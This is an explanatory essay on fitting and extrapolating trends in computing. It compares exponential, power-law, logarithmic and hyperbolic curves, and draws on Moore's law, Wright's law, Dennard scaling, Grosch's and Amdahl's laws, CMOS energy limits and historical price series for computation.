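# Whether computing performance, cost and AI capability follow power laws

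## Exponentials, power laws and logarithms, and how to tell them apart

Computation has become cheaper for more than a century, and for about a decade AI systems have become more capable as their developers used more computing power to train them. Engineers, economists and AI researchers describe these trends with exponentials, power laws, logarithms and double exponentials. The choice of curve matters because two curves can fit the same past prices and still give different forecasts. If the price of computing falls by the same factor every year, buyers only have to wait for it to get cheaper. If it instead falls by the same factor each time the total number of chips ever made doubles, the speed of the decline depends on how quickly factories keep doubling that total.

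Researchers count computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. An AI model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Researchers usually measure hardware by its price-performance, which is the number of operations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. People now often state Moore's law in terms of computation per unit of cost (Berleant, Kodali and colleagues, *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, 2021), but Gordon Moore's own claim was narrower.

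Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, observed that the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had doubled roughly every year. Moore, then research director at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, expected this to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 components by 1975. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed the growth to three sources. Chip area had grown about 20-fold since 1959, finer lines had raised density about 32-fold, and cleverer circuits and devices had contributed the remaining factor of about 100. He thought cleverer design could add at most another factor of four, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

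Both statements describe change over time by a constant factor per year, so both are exponentials, not power laws. The 1965 article does contain a power law for costs at a single date. For simple circuits, cost per component was nearly inversely proportional to the number of components, which is a power law with exponent −1. This relationship held up to about 50 components, beyond which a growing share of defective chips pushed the cost per component back up. Whether something follows a power law therefore depends on which variable is meant, whether time, cumulative production, money or compute.

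### Six curves and their axes

In the formulas below, t is time, x is any other variable (units produced, dollars, FLOP) and the remaining letters are constants.

| Curve | Formula | Straight line when one plots |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | y = A·e^(gt) | log y against t |
| Power law | y = a·x^b | log y against log x |
| Logarithmic relation | y = a + b·log x | y against log x |
| Double exponential | log y = c + e^(p + qt) | log(log y − c) against t |
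| Hyperbolic growth | y = K/(T − t)^k | log y against log(T − t), the logarithm of the time left |
| Sigmoid (logistic form) | y = L/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | log(y/(L − y)) against t |

An exponential has a fixed doubling time, equal to 0.69/g. In a power law, multiplying x by a given factor always multiplies y by a corresponding fixed factor. With b = −0.5, for example, y halves whenever x quadruples. A power law doesn't determine a doubling time unless we also know how fast x grows. In a logarithmic relation, each tenfold increase in x adds the same amount to y.

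The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed the double exponential for computing. Its growth rate itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time reaches zero at the finite date T. With k = 1, the quantity doubles whenever the time left before T halves. In a famous case from 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and co-authors fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 historical estimates of world population and found that it went to infinity on 13 November 2026. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) recounts that population was doubling about every 30 years at the time. The formula implied a doubling time of five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

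A sigmoid looks like an exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling L. When the quantity is at 1% of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early growth is only 1% too high. At 10% of the ceiling it is 11% too high, and at 50% it is too high by a factor of two. The quantity goes from 1% to 50% of the ceiling in fewer than seven of the original doubling times, so the slowdown is hard to detect until late. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (2021) cites earlier work that found sigmoids compatible with the record of transistor performance, which most accounts describe as a plain exponential.

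These patterns are also harder to tell apart because many people call anything that grows quickly "exponential". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* traces a dispute between Kurzweil and the researcher Ilkka Tuomi to this habit. Tuomi denied that computing trends were exponential in the strict sense of growing by the same percentage every year. Kurzweil answered as though Tuomi had called progress linear, which Tuomi had not.

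### When an exponential is also a power law

An exponential in time and a power law in production can describe exactly the same history. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, credit Devendra Sahal with pointing this out in 1979. The algebra is short. Suppose that y and x both grow (or shrink) exponentially:

y = A·e^(at) and x = B·e^(bt).

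The second equation gives t = ln(x/B)/b. Substituting this into the first gives

y = A·(x/B)^(a/b).

Time has dropped out, and y is a power law in x with exponent a/b.

Suppose the cost of a chip halves every two years while the total number ever made doubles every year. After ten years, the cost has halved five times, to 1/32 of its starting value, and cumulative output has doubled ten times, to 1,024 times its starting value. Cost is therefore proportional to cumulative output raised to the power −0.5, since 1,024^(−0.5) = 1/32. Plotting the logarithm of cost against the year gives a straight line, and so does plotting it against the logarithm of cumulative output. The second relationship is an example of Wright's law, the claim that unit cost falls as a power law of the total number of units ever produced, which Theodore Wright put forward for airplanes in 1936.

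Suppose production then slows, so that cumulative output doubles only every four years. The first analyst still expects cost to fall 32-fold over the next decade. The second expects it to fall only 2.4-fold, because cumulative output will grow only 5.7-fold. Their forecasts differ by a factor of 13, and they could not have determined from the first ten years of data which was right.

Real data can also fail to distinguish an exponential from a power law. Berleant and colleagues fitted both curves to the working lives of spacecraft that explored the Moon, planets and other bodies. An exponential in time, with a doubling time of seven years, had a root-mean-square error of 2.485, while a power law in the number of craft, with an exponent of about 2.5, had an error of 2.459. For satellites, however, the number ending their lives each year rose quickly and then levelled off, and the two fitted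 curves gave noticeably different forecasts.

Theory predicts that contrast. Lafond and colleagues show that no cost data can distinguish the two laws as long as cumulative production grows at a constant rate. Only years when production surges or stalls can reveal whether cost follows time or cumulative production. Even if cost clearly followed production, the direction of cause would remain uncertain. Higher production may lower costs, but lower prices also lead people to buy more, which may raise production.

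A substitution similar to Sahal's applies to AI. Suppose a test score rises by five points with each tenfold increase in training compute, which is a logarithmic relation, and developers increase compute tenfold every two years. The score then rises linearly with time, by 2.5 points a year. Someone who looked only at scores over time would be wrong to expect that rate to continue if compute growth slowed.

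### Short ranges and floors

Power laws with very small exponents are hard to tell from logarithms. Take y = x^(−0.05) and let x run from 1 to 1,000, so that y falls from 1 to 0.708. Then draw a straight line between those two end points on a chart whose horizontal axis is logarithmic. Over the whole thousandfold range the line and the curve never differ by more than about 1.5%, which ordinary measurement noise would hide. Beyond the range they separate:

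| x | Power law x^(−0.05) | Straight line in log x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 32 | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| 1 million | 0.501 | 0.416 |
| 1 billion | 0.355 | 0.124 |
| 1 trillion | 0.251 | −0.168 |

The line reaches zero when x is about 19 billion and then goes negative, which is impossible for a price or an error rate, while the power law always stays above zero. A steeper exponent would have made the two easy to tell apart. With x^(−0.5) over the same range, the line and the curve differ almost threefold in the middle. As b approaches zero, (x^b − 1)/b approaches ln x, so a power law with a tiny exponent is nearly a logarithm. This matters for neural scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a language model's error to its size, data or training compute, because some of them have exponents this small.

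Many quantities fall towards a floor, a minimum c that no amount of x can remove, and the right formula is then y = c + a·x^b. On logarithmic axes, y follows a curve and only y − c gives a straight line. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) works through a clear case with American data from 1882 to 2006. Coal-fired electricity cannot cost less than the coal burned to make it, however cheap the plant becomes. Plants became cheaper to build from 1902 to 1970, and their average efficiency rose from below 3% to above 30% before it stalled, but the price of coal fluctuated without any long-term trend.

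A power law that ignores a floor can fit the data well but produce large errors when extrapolated. Suppose the true cost is 1 + 9·x^(−0.5), which falls from 10 to 1.9 as x goes from 1 to 100. A pure power law through those two points predicts a cost of 0.36 at x = 10,000, but the true cost is 1.09, about three times as high. Adding a floor, c, to the formula can correct this, but early data seldom show where the floor is because the curve has hardly begun to flatten. A wrong estimate of c also distorts the exponent.

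### Comparing rival curves and predicting unseen data

Several curves usually fit the same data. One way to choose between them is to compare how probable each fitted curve makes the observations, with a penalty for every adjustable constant, because a curve with more constants would otherwise nearly always score better. A common version is the Bayesian information criterion, which is the number of constants times the logarithm of the number of data points, minus twice the log likelihood. Lower values are better.

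Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, applied this criterion to six long records of computing, storage and communication. They tried a plain exponential, a hyperbola, a double exponential and an exponential with one break in its slope. They could reject the plain exponential, but the other three scored too closely to rank. The curves fitted with those three nearly coincided within the data but diverged widely a few decades past it. The broken exponential fitted well, but it is a poor guide to the future because nothing in its formula rules out another change in slope next year.

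Prediction is a harder test of a curve than goodness of fit. In cross-validation, an analyst hides part of the data, fits each candidate curve to the rest and scores it on the hidden part. For trends, points hidden at random mostly fall within the range where all the candidates agree, so they do little to distinguish them. In a hindcast, the analyst hides everything after some date and tests how well each curve extrapolates. The equivalent for AI training is to fit curves to small training runs and predict the results of larger ones.

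Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, systematically hindcast the costs of 62 technologies. For each past year, they fitted each rule to only the earlier data, forecast every later year on record, and measured the error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. A rule that combined time and cumulative production fitted the earlier data well but made large, erratic errors on the later data, a sign of overfitting that goodness of fit alone would not have revealed. A weakness of hindcasting is that researchers testing Wright's law usually supply the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would also have had to guess.

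A forecast from a short record can miss badly even when the curve has the right shape. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which it moves each year by a constant average step plus a random shock. In the simplest version, a forecast τ years ahead from m yearly changes has an expected squared error of K²·(τ + τ²/m), where K is the typical size of a shock. The term τ comes from future shocks, and the term τ²/m comes from error in estimating the average step. With five yearly changes and a horizon of twenty years, the terms are 20 and 80, so four-fifths of the expected squared error comes from the short record. With forty yearly changes, the second term drops to 10.

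A curve with the wrong shape can also predict well for decades. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that world population was ahead of the hyperbolic curve in 1994, about halfway between von Foerster's paper and the doomsday it predicted. Population growth had already peaked in the 1960s as birth rates began to fall, but by Shendruk's comparison the formula stayed close to the real numbers until the 1990s. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) put the population at about 8.3 billion in October 2026, a month before the formula required it to be infinite.

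## What chip engineering predicts

A curve fitted to past data describes a trend without explaining it, so it can't predict when the trend will change. Chip engineers can sometimes explain it. From the physics of a transistor, they can derive true power laws for how its speed and power consumption depend on its size. They also have rougher rules, based on comparing machines, for how much extra performance a larger computer or processor provides. None of these formulas includes time, but they produced exponential trends because manufacturers shrank transistors by about the same factor every two years or so. Substituting an exponential change in size into a power law gives an exponential trend, as Sahal described for cost and production.

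### Dennard scaling

A transistor in a processor is a switch. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, lets current flow between two others, the source and the drain. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the silicon beneath it, and the circuit must charge the gate to turn the switch on. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when a manufacturer divides all of a transistor's dimensions and its operating voltage by the same factor k. Voltage and distance shrink together, so the electric field inside the transistor stays the same and the transistor keeps working in much the same way.

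The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) and Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) set out the proportions from which the rest follows. Each transistor covers 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit on the same chip. The gate's capacitance, which is the charge it holds per volt, is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator, so it falls to (1/k²)/(1/k) = 1/k of its former value. The charge needed to switch the transistor is capacitance times voltage, so it falls to 1/k². The current that delivers this charge falls only to 1/k, so switching takes 1/k of the former time and the clock can run k times as fast.

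The energy used in each switch is proportional to capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls by a factor of k³. Each transistor switches k times as often, so its power falls by a factor of k². This exactly offsets the k²-fold increase in the number of transistors and keeps power per unit of chip area constant.

Each generation of chips typically had k = 1.4. The last column below shows what would happen if the voltage stayed fixed while the clock still sped up by a factor of 1.4.

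| Quantity | Change per generation | With k = 1.4 | With k = 1.4 and fixed voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | k² | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Clock rate | k | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Energy per switch | 1/k³ | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1.00 | 1.96 |

After five generations of full scaling, a chip of the same area has 29 times as many transistors, runs its clock 5.4 times as fast and gives off no more heat. Each switch uses about 1/156 as much energy.

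Turning this into a forecast requires a pace. If density doubles every two years, k is √2 per two years and the energy per switch should halve every 1.33 years. Shape of Code, a blog that reanalyses data on computing, fitted an exponential to estimates of switching energy and found an early decline of e^(−0.52t), with t in years, which also halves every 1.33 years. Some of that agreement must be luck, because manufacturers followed Dennard's rule for voltage during only part of the period.

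*Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* shows that manufacturers followed the scaling rules only loosely. Processor voltage stayed at 5 volts through four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. In that period manufacturers held down power by moving to CMOS, a circuit design that draws substantial current only while it switches and that cut a processor's power about tenfold. Voltage then fell in step with transistor size for about a decade. Even so, power density rose 30-fold, largely because designers doubled clock rates in each generation, while the scaling rules allowed only a 1.4-fold increase.

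### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor counts as on above a threshold voltage. Below it, a small current still leaks through, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold is lowered. The thermal voltage kT/q sets the scale of that exponential, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and q the charge of an electron. It is about 26 millivolts at room temperature and doesn't change with the transistor's size. In an ideal transistor, each 60-millivolt cut in the threshold multiplies the leakage by ten. Lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.21 volts, a single generation of Dennard scaling, therefore raises leakage about 30-fold.

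Engineers therefore stopped lowering the threshold. The supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold for the transistor to switch quickly, so it fell slowly or not at all after the 130-nanometre generation, according to Horowitz and colleagues. Manufacturers had also thinned the insulator under the gate as far as they could, because below about seven atoms thick it let too much current through. In 2007 they replaced it with materials such as hafnium oxide, which allowed transistors to keep shrinking, but by then processor clock rates had stopped rising.

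The fixed-voltage column of the table shows why clock speeds had to stop rising. If they had kept rising, power per unit area would have nearly doubled with each generation. Even with a constant clock, it rises by a factor of 1.4, because twice as many transistors each use 0.71 times the energy. Designers must then leave a growing share of the chip idle at any moment, slow the clock, or find ways to do the same work with fewer switches. With a fixed voltage and density still doubling every two years, the energy per switch should halve every four years. Shape of Code found a later decline of e^(−0.22t), which halves the energy about every 3.2 years. That is closer to four years than to the original 1.33, and the remaining gap is consistent with a voltage that was still falling slowly.

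Dennard's paper had already noted that not all voltages could scale, so engineers knew about this limit three decades before they reached it. The equations gave the right exponents both while voltage fell with size and after it stopped falling. They could not predict when it would stop, because that depended on choices outside the theory, such as the switch to CMOS and how much heat buyers would tolerate. Forecasters who knew about leakage also got the timing of its effects wrong. In the early 2000s the industry's roadmap predicted that leakage would dominate processor power by the end of the decade. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that later measurements still found most of the power going into switching, including one from 2014 that put leakage below 2%. In the 2010s manufacturers adopted the FinFET, a transistor that has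 a raised fin for its channel and leaks orders of magnitude less.

The theory also leaves out manufacturing cost. Shrinking by k cuts the cost per transistor by a factor of k² only if processing a square millimetre of silicon costs no more than before. If that cost rises by 40% while density doubles, a transistor gets only 30% cheaper, and if the cost also doubles, a transistor gets no cheaper at all. The computer architect John Hennessy (2019) noted that as Moore's law slowed, designers could no longer ignore the cost of even unused transistors. Names such as "3 nanometres" do not help estimate density or cost, because they no longer correspond to the size of anything on the chip.

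### Larger machines and larger processors

Dennard scaling compares transistors of different generations, while Grosch's law is the oldest of the rules that compare machines built at the same time. In 1953 Herb Grosch wrote that to do a calculation ten times as cheaply, one had to do it a hundred times as fast. In his example, quoted in Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025), one multiplication cost four cents on a desk calculator, while a large computer did 25 for a cent. People usually restate the rule as a power law in which performance rises with the square of cost. A computer that rents for twice as much should then do four times the work, which halves the cost of each calculation, so sharing one very large machine saves money.

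Kenneth Knight of Stanford tested Grosch's rule in 1966. He estimated the speed of 225 computers introduced between 1944 and 1963 from their arithmetic, memory and input-output timings, with separate weights for scientific and commercial work. He then fitted a power law to the machines introduced from 1950 on, allowing the line to shift from one group of years to the next. Performance rose as cost to the power 1.92 for scientific work and 2.18 for commercial work, both close to Grosch's exponent of 2.

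Knight doubted that this evidence for Grosch's law was conclusive. The law was so well known that manufacturers may have used it to set their rents, in which case the data would fit it whatever the machines cost to build. The law also failed for the most powerful machines of the time, including IBM's Stretch, which gave fewer operations per dollar than smaller computers. Knight concluded that at any given time there is a size beyond which extra power becomes very expensive.

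Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) repeated the fit with modern methods. The commercial exponent was 2.38, fairly near Knight's, but the scientific one was 3.56, and the blogger could not explain the difference. One possible cause is that Knight removed machines that fell well below the line for their year and then fitted again. For computers from 1963 to 1967, both analyses gave exponents between 2.5 and 3.1. Grosch's law had therefore failed by then, because large machines gave even more performance per dollar than it implied.

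Later evidence went against Grosch's law. Ein-Dor's *Grosch's law re-revisited* found that the rule seemed to hold within each size class of computer, but not between classes. A reply, *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"*, found different slopes for different classes and concluded that the law no longer applied to minicomputers. *Economies of scale in computing* found constant returns to scale in the 1980s, meaning that twice the money bought about twice the computing. By the early 1990s, cheap microprocessors had driven the older kinds of machine out of the market. The exponent of 2 described one industry's products and prices for about a decade, and it had no physical derivation that could have shown when it would stop applying.

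For a single processor, by contrast, performance grows more slowly than area. Fred Pollack of Intel compared successive processor designs made with the same manufacturing technology, to isolate the effect of design. The i486 took up 3.1 times the area of the i386, the Pentium 3.2 times that of the i486, and the Pentium Pro 2.1 times that of the Pentium. Pollack, whose slides described Intel as "on the Wrong Side of a Square Law", summarised the pattern as two to three times the area for 1.5 to 1.7 times the performance on integer arithmetic. The square roots of two and three are 1.41 and 1.73, so performance rose roughly as the square root of area, a power law with exponent 0.5.

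Pollack's rule and Dennard scaling together account for much of the growth in processor performance in the 1990s. Each generation gave designers a clock 1.4 times as fast and twice as many transistors, which a better design could turn into about 1.4 times the performance. Together, these gains doubled performance at constant power. When clock speeds stopped rising, performance grew only as the square root of the number of transistors.

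### Many cores and specialised chips

Pollack's rule also implies that designers can get more performance from the same area by using several small cores instead of one large one. A core four units in area has twice the performance of a one-unit core, while four one-unit cores have up to four times the performance if the work divides evenly among them. Slower cores also save energy. If running at half speed lets a core use 30% less voltage, each operation takes about half the energy, and two such cores match the original's output using about half the power. From the mid-2000s, manufacturers put more cores on each chip instead of raising its clock rate. By Hennessy's count, processors went from one core to about 32 over four decades, and from 3 megahertz to 4 gigahertz. This 1,300-fold rise in clock rate was the largest single contribution to a roughly million-fold gain in throughput.

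In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), Gene Amdahl argued that work that cannot be divided among processors would severely limit parallel machines. For about ten years, some 40% of the instructions that computers executed had gone on organising data, which seemed to require sequential steps. Amdahl thought that programmers might halve this share but would probably never cut it by two-thirds. If a fifth of the work must run in sequence, even infinitely many processors can finish the job only five times faster. If the sequential share is a little under a seventh, the limit is about seven times faster.

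Later writers put the argument into a formula. If a fraction p of a job can run in parallel on n processors, the speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If 95% of a program's work can run in parallel (p = 0.95), ten processors give a speed-up of 6.9, a hundred give 16.8 and a thousand give 19.6. The speed-up stays below 20 however many processors are added. On logarithmic axes, the curve starts with a slope near 1, has a slope of one half at 19 processors, and is almost flat at a thousand. A power law would have a constant slope, so this curve is not one, although someone who measured only the first few processors could easily mistake it for one.

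Amdahl reasoned from Grosch's law that doubling the hardware in a single machine should quadruple its performance. Joining two processors to a shared memory, by contrast, took 2.2 times the hardware and gave only 1.8 times the performance. The comparison depended on single processors continuing to improve, and he admitted that it was hard to foresee how engineers would remove their bottlenecks. His limit on parallel work still holds for a job of fixed size, but it matters less when p, the share of the work that can run in parallel, is high. Training neural networks has a very high p because it consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a chip can compute many entries of the result at the same time.

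Such work also suits specialised chips. A general-purpose processor spends much of its energy fetching and decoding instructions. Graphics processors (GPUs) reduce this overhead by sharing one set of control circuits among many arithmetic units, and Google's tensor processing units do so even more, but both are good at fewer things. Ho and colleagues estimate how much of the overhead remains in Nvidia's H100, a leading data-centre GPU in 2023. It has 80 billion transistors, or about 148,000 for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of those transistors are used for these operations, that is about ten times the roughly 4,800 that a 16-bit multiplier alone needs.

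Shorter numbers save energy too. A simple multiplier's circuitry grows with the square of the number of bits, so going from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic could cut the energy per operation about 16-fold. Neither gain can continue for long, since a designer can remove the overhead only once and 4-bit numbers leave few bits to drop. A chart of operations per dollar or per joule that combines these gains with those from smaller transistors may show a smooth exponential, even though some of the gains are close to running out.

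### Energy efficiency and its physical limits

Jonathan Koomey and colleagues measured the energy efficiency of computing in computations per joule. It doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to about 2000, a trend known as Koomey's law. After 2000 the doubling time lengthened to about 2.6 years. Over a decade, efficiency improves 83-fold at the first rate and 14-fold at the second. Ho and colleagues cite a similar figure for GPUs doing 32-bit arithmetic, whose efficiency doubled about every 2.7 years over the 15 years to 2023.

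The slowdown after 2000 is what we would expect once voltages stopped falling. The earlier trend is harder to explain because it began almost three decades before Dennard's paper, with vacuum tubes, to which his equations do not apply. Since the exponential trend continued through the change from tubes to transistors, the physics of either technology alone cannot explain its whole slope.

Physics sets a lower limit on energy use. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, about 240 million times as much. That ratio greatly overstates the room for improvement, because one operation involves many bits and a switch working at Landauer's limit would make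 constant errors.

Ho and colleagues estimated a more practical ceiling on the energy efficiency of CMOS chips. They assumed that a reliable switch needs between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and that a 4-bit operation needs between 30 and 3,000 switches. They then added the energy for charging the wires between transistors, which now exceeds the energy for switching. The capacitance of a centimetre of wire stayed at about 2 picofarads from 2007 to 2022 while transistors kept shrinking. Fetching data from outside the chip takes even more energy. Reading one bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules, so reading a 16-bit number takes around 500 times the energy of the arithmetic done on it.

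Drawing values at random from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Converted to 16-bit arithmetic, this is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, which gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. Much of the possible gain depends on lowering the voltage, which engineers have struggled to do for two decades. The estimate allows anything from 0.6 volts down to 0.1, compared with about 0.7 today. The energy for charging wires is proportional to the square of the voltage, so the lowest value alone would cut that energy 49-fold.

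If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, a 207-fold improvement on Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, would take about 21 years, until the early 2040s. If the ceiling were five times higher or lower, that date would move by only about six years. The estimate covers chips that store information as electric charge and lose the energy as heat at every switch. Reversible circuits, which recover most of that energy, could in principle exceed the ceiling, but they would require a very different kind of chip.

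The cost of electricity also limits how cheap computation can become. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it at full power for five years at ten cents per kilowatt-hour cost about $3,000 more. If the chip became ten times cheaper to buy but no more efficient, the total would fall from $33,000 to $6,000, a factor of 5.5, and the electricity would still cost $3,000 even if the chip were free.

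## Measured prices of computation since the nineteenth century

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) measured how quickly computation became cheaper, using the prices and speeds of 253 devices, from pencil-and-paper arithmetic to the computers of 2006. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, wanted to measure the price of the work a computer does, whereas official statistics mostly tracked the prices of its components.

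### How Nordhaus built his series

Nordhaus defined one unit of computing power as the speed of a person who, calculating by hand, adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. An office adding machine of 1900 could do little except add, while buyers in 2006 wanted computers for word processing, chess and image recognition. No single task suits both kinds of machine, so Nordhaus changed the tasks as the machines changed and linked the results into one index.

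For machines up to about 1944, he mostly used the time an addition took. For computers from then until the 1970s, he relied largely on the formula Kenneth Knight had used to test Grosch's law. For later machines he used benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs run on many computers. He converted one scale to another through reference machines such as the VAX 11/780, a minicomputer about 150 million times as powerful as a person calculating with a pencil.

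Cost is simpler to estimate. Nordhaus spread each machine's price over its working life, assuming a real interest rate of 10%, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year, and added estimated running costs. An error of 10 or 20% in these assumptions hardly matters because the prices in the series vary by a factor of trillions.

Small errors at each link in such a chain could add up, so Nordhaus checked the final result directly. A colleague ran a test on a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer, which did 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. By that test the machine was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as powerful as a person, compared with 4.1 × 10¹¹ times by the linked index. The two figures differ by only about 15%, though the test covered just arithmetic.

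The early data are less reliable. Nordhaus found performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940, but considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for the same early machine could differ by a factor of three. Some of the evidence came from advertising or contests. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that its adding machine let a clerk add a column of figures six times as fast as by hand. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a champion with an abacus beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan.

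### A break in the 1940s

Nordhaus estimated that computing improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion in total, depending on the measure. In his main results, speed increased by a factor of 2.05 trillion between 1850 and 2006, and the amount of computation an inflation-adjusted dollar could buy increased by a factor of 7.1 trillion. Relative to wages, computation became 73 trillion times cheaper.

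If computation per dollar had grown as a single exponential, it would have doubled about every 3.7 years throughout. To test this, Nordhaus fitted connected straight lines to the logarithm of the price, letting the slope change in 1945 and every ten years after that. He gave the slopes in natural logarithms, so a rate of 69% a year means a doubling every year. The table converts them.

| Period | Fall in price, natural logarithms | Gain in computation per dollar | Doubling time |
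|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% a year | 0.6% a year | 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 84% | 1.1 years |

The trend before 1945 is so slight that it may be zero. Nordhaus dated the change with a Chow test, which checks whether separate trends before and after a given year fit better than one trend throughout. A break in 1944 fitted best, but not clearly better than a break in nearby years. The break came as electronic computers began to replace mechanical calculators.

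A single exponential fits this history poorly. One drawn from 1850 to 2006 implies that computation had become about 55 million times cheaper by 1944. In Nordhaus's data, it had become only five times cheaper with the typical device of 1900 to 1939. Errors of a factor of three in the early figures are far too small to explain the difference.

Extrapolating a single exponential would also have been unreliable after 1945. A forecaster in 1985 who extended the previous decade's trend would have expected computation to become about nine times cheaper by 1995, but at the rate Nordhaus estimated, it became about 1,700 times cheaper. Only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 stand out clearly from the noise. The slowdown after 1975 is borderline, and a second method, based on the typical machine of each decade, gave somewhat different dates for it. Nordhaus left its timing and cause unresolved.

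These results also fit poorly with a growth rate that rises steadily, as in Kurzweil's double exponential. The rate jumped in the 1940s, drifted down for four decades and then jumped again. A steadily rising rate could match the slow growth at the start and the fast growth at the end, but not the four decades when growth slowed.

Nordhaus's estimate is probably too low because of the choice of tasks. Computers of 2006 did work that no earlier machine could have done at any price, and an index based on that work would have fallen even faster. The choice of benchmark can also matter over shorter periods. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar rose 62% a year in natural logarithms on Nordhaus's index but 52% on WorldBench, a set of tests for personal computers. Over the decade, these rates compound to gains of 490-fold and 180-fold.

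The US government's price index for computers and peripherals fell 18.7% a year relative to other prices from 1969 to 2004, while Nordhaus's price of computing power fell 50.7% a year over nearly the same period. He gave two reasons for the difference. The official indexes didn't measure performance, and computers had come to include much besides computing power. In late 2005, for example, an $809 Dell contained a $218 processor. Nordhaus thought the second reason was more important, but by his own calculation, removing the extras would speed up the price decline by only about three percentage points a year.

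### Processors after 2000

In 2007, Nordhaus saw no sign of a slowdown. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, a University of Cambridge working paper, extended his approach to 2022 and found a large slowdown. They matched chip prices to the scores of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, on benchmarks from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation. They linked successive versions of the benchmarks using computers that testers had rated on both.

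Integer and floating-point tests each have a "speed" version, which times a single task, and a "rate" version, which counts how many tasks the machine completes in a given time, so there are four kinds of score. Chips with many cores do well on the rate tests even when each core is no faster than before. Coyle and Hampton allow the trend to change in 2005, soon after the end of Dennard scaling, and again in 2015. The table shows the annual gain in performance per inflation-adjusted dollar.

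| Score | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, rate | 80% | 29% | 12% |
| Integer, speed | 29% | 15% | 6% |
| Floating point, rate | 82% | 27% | 10% |
| Floating point, speed | 43% | 21% | −13% |
| Average of the four | 57% | 23% | 3% |

Their tables contain smaller numbers because they use base-10 logarithms. The average decline of 19.5% for 2000 to 2005 is 45% in natural logarithms, so the drop from Nordhaus's 60.8% for 1995 to 2006 is smaller than it looks. The later slowdown appears on either scale. At the average rate for 2015 to 2022, performance per dollar would take about 21 years to double.

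That average combines very different results. A company running thousands of separate tasks on a server still got 10 to 12% more for its money each year, while someone waiting for a single floating-point calculation got less. Hampton (2023), in *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle*, estimates that the cost of CPU computing fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold over two decades, depending on the score used.

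The date of the slowdown is uncertain too. The working paper's summary places it in the mid-2010s, "but not earlier", although three of the four scores in its regressions also show a clear slowdown after 2005. The journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), moved the date to 2010. Because Coyle and Hampton chose the break years in advance, their regressions can measure how much the trend changed around those years but, unlike Nordhaus's test, cannot find when it changed.

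By 2022 much of the growth in computing was taking place on graphics processors, and Coyle and Hampton tried to include them in their estimates. No one had good data on how much computing ran on each kind of chip, so they tried several assumptions. Performance per dollar for computing as a whole rose about 4% a year after 2015 if graphics processors made up 5% of the total by 2022, and about 21% a year if they made up half. The estimate therefore depended mostly on the assumed share of graphics processors.

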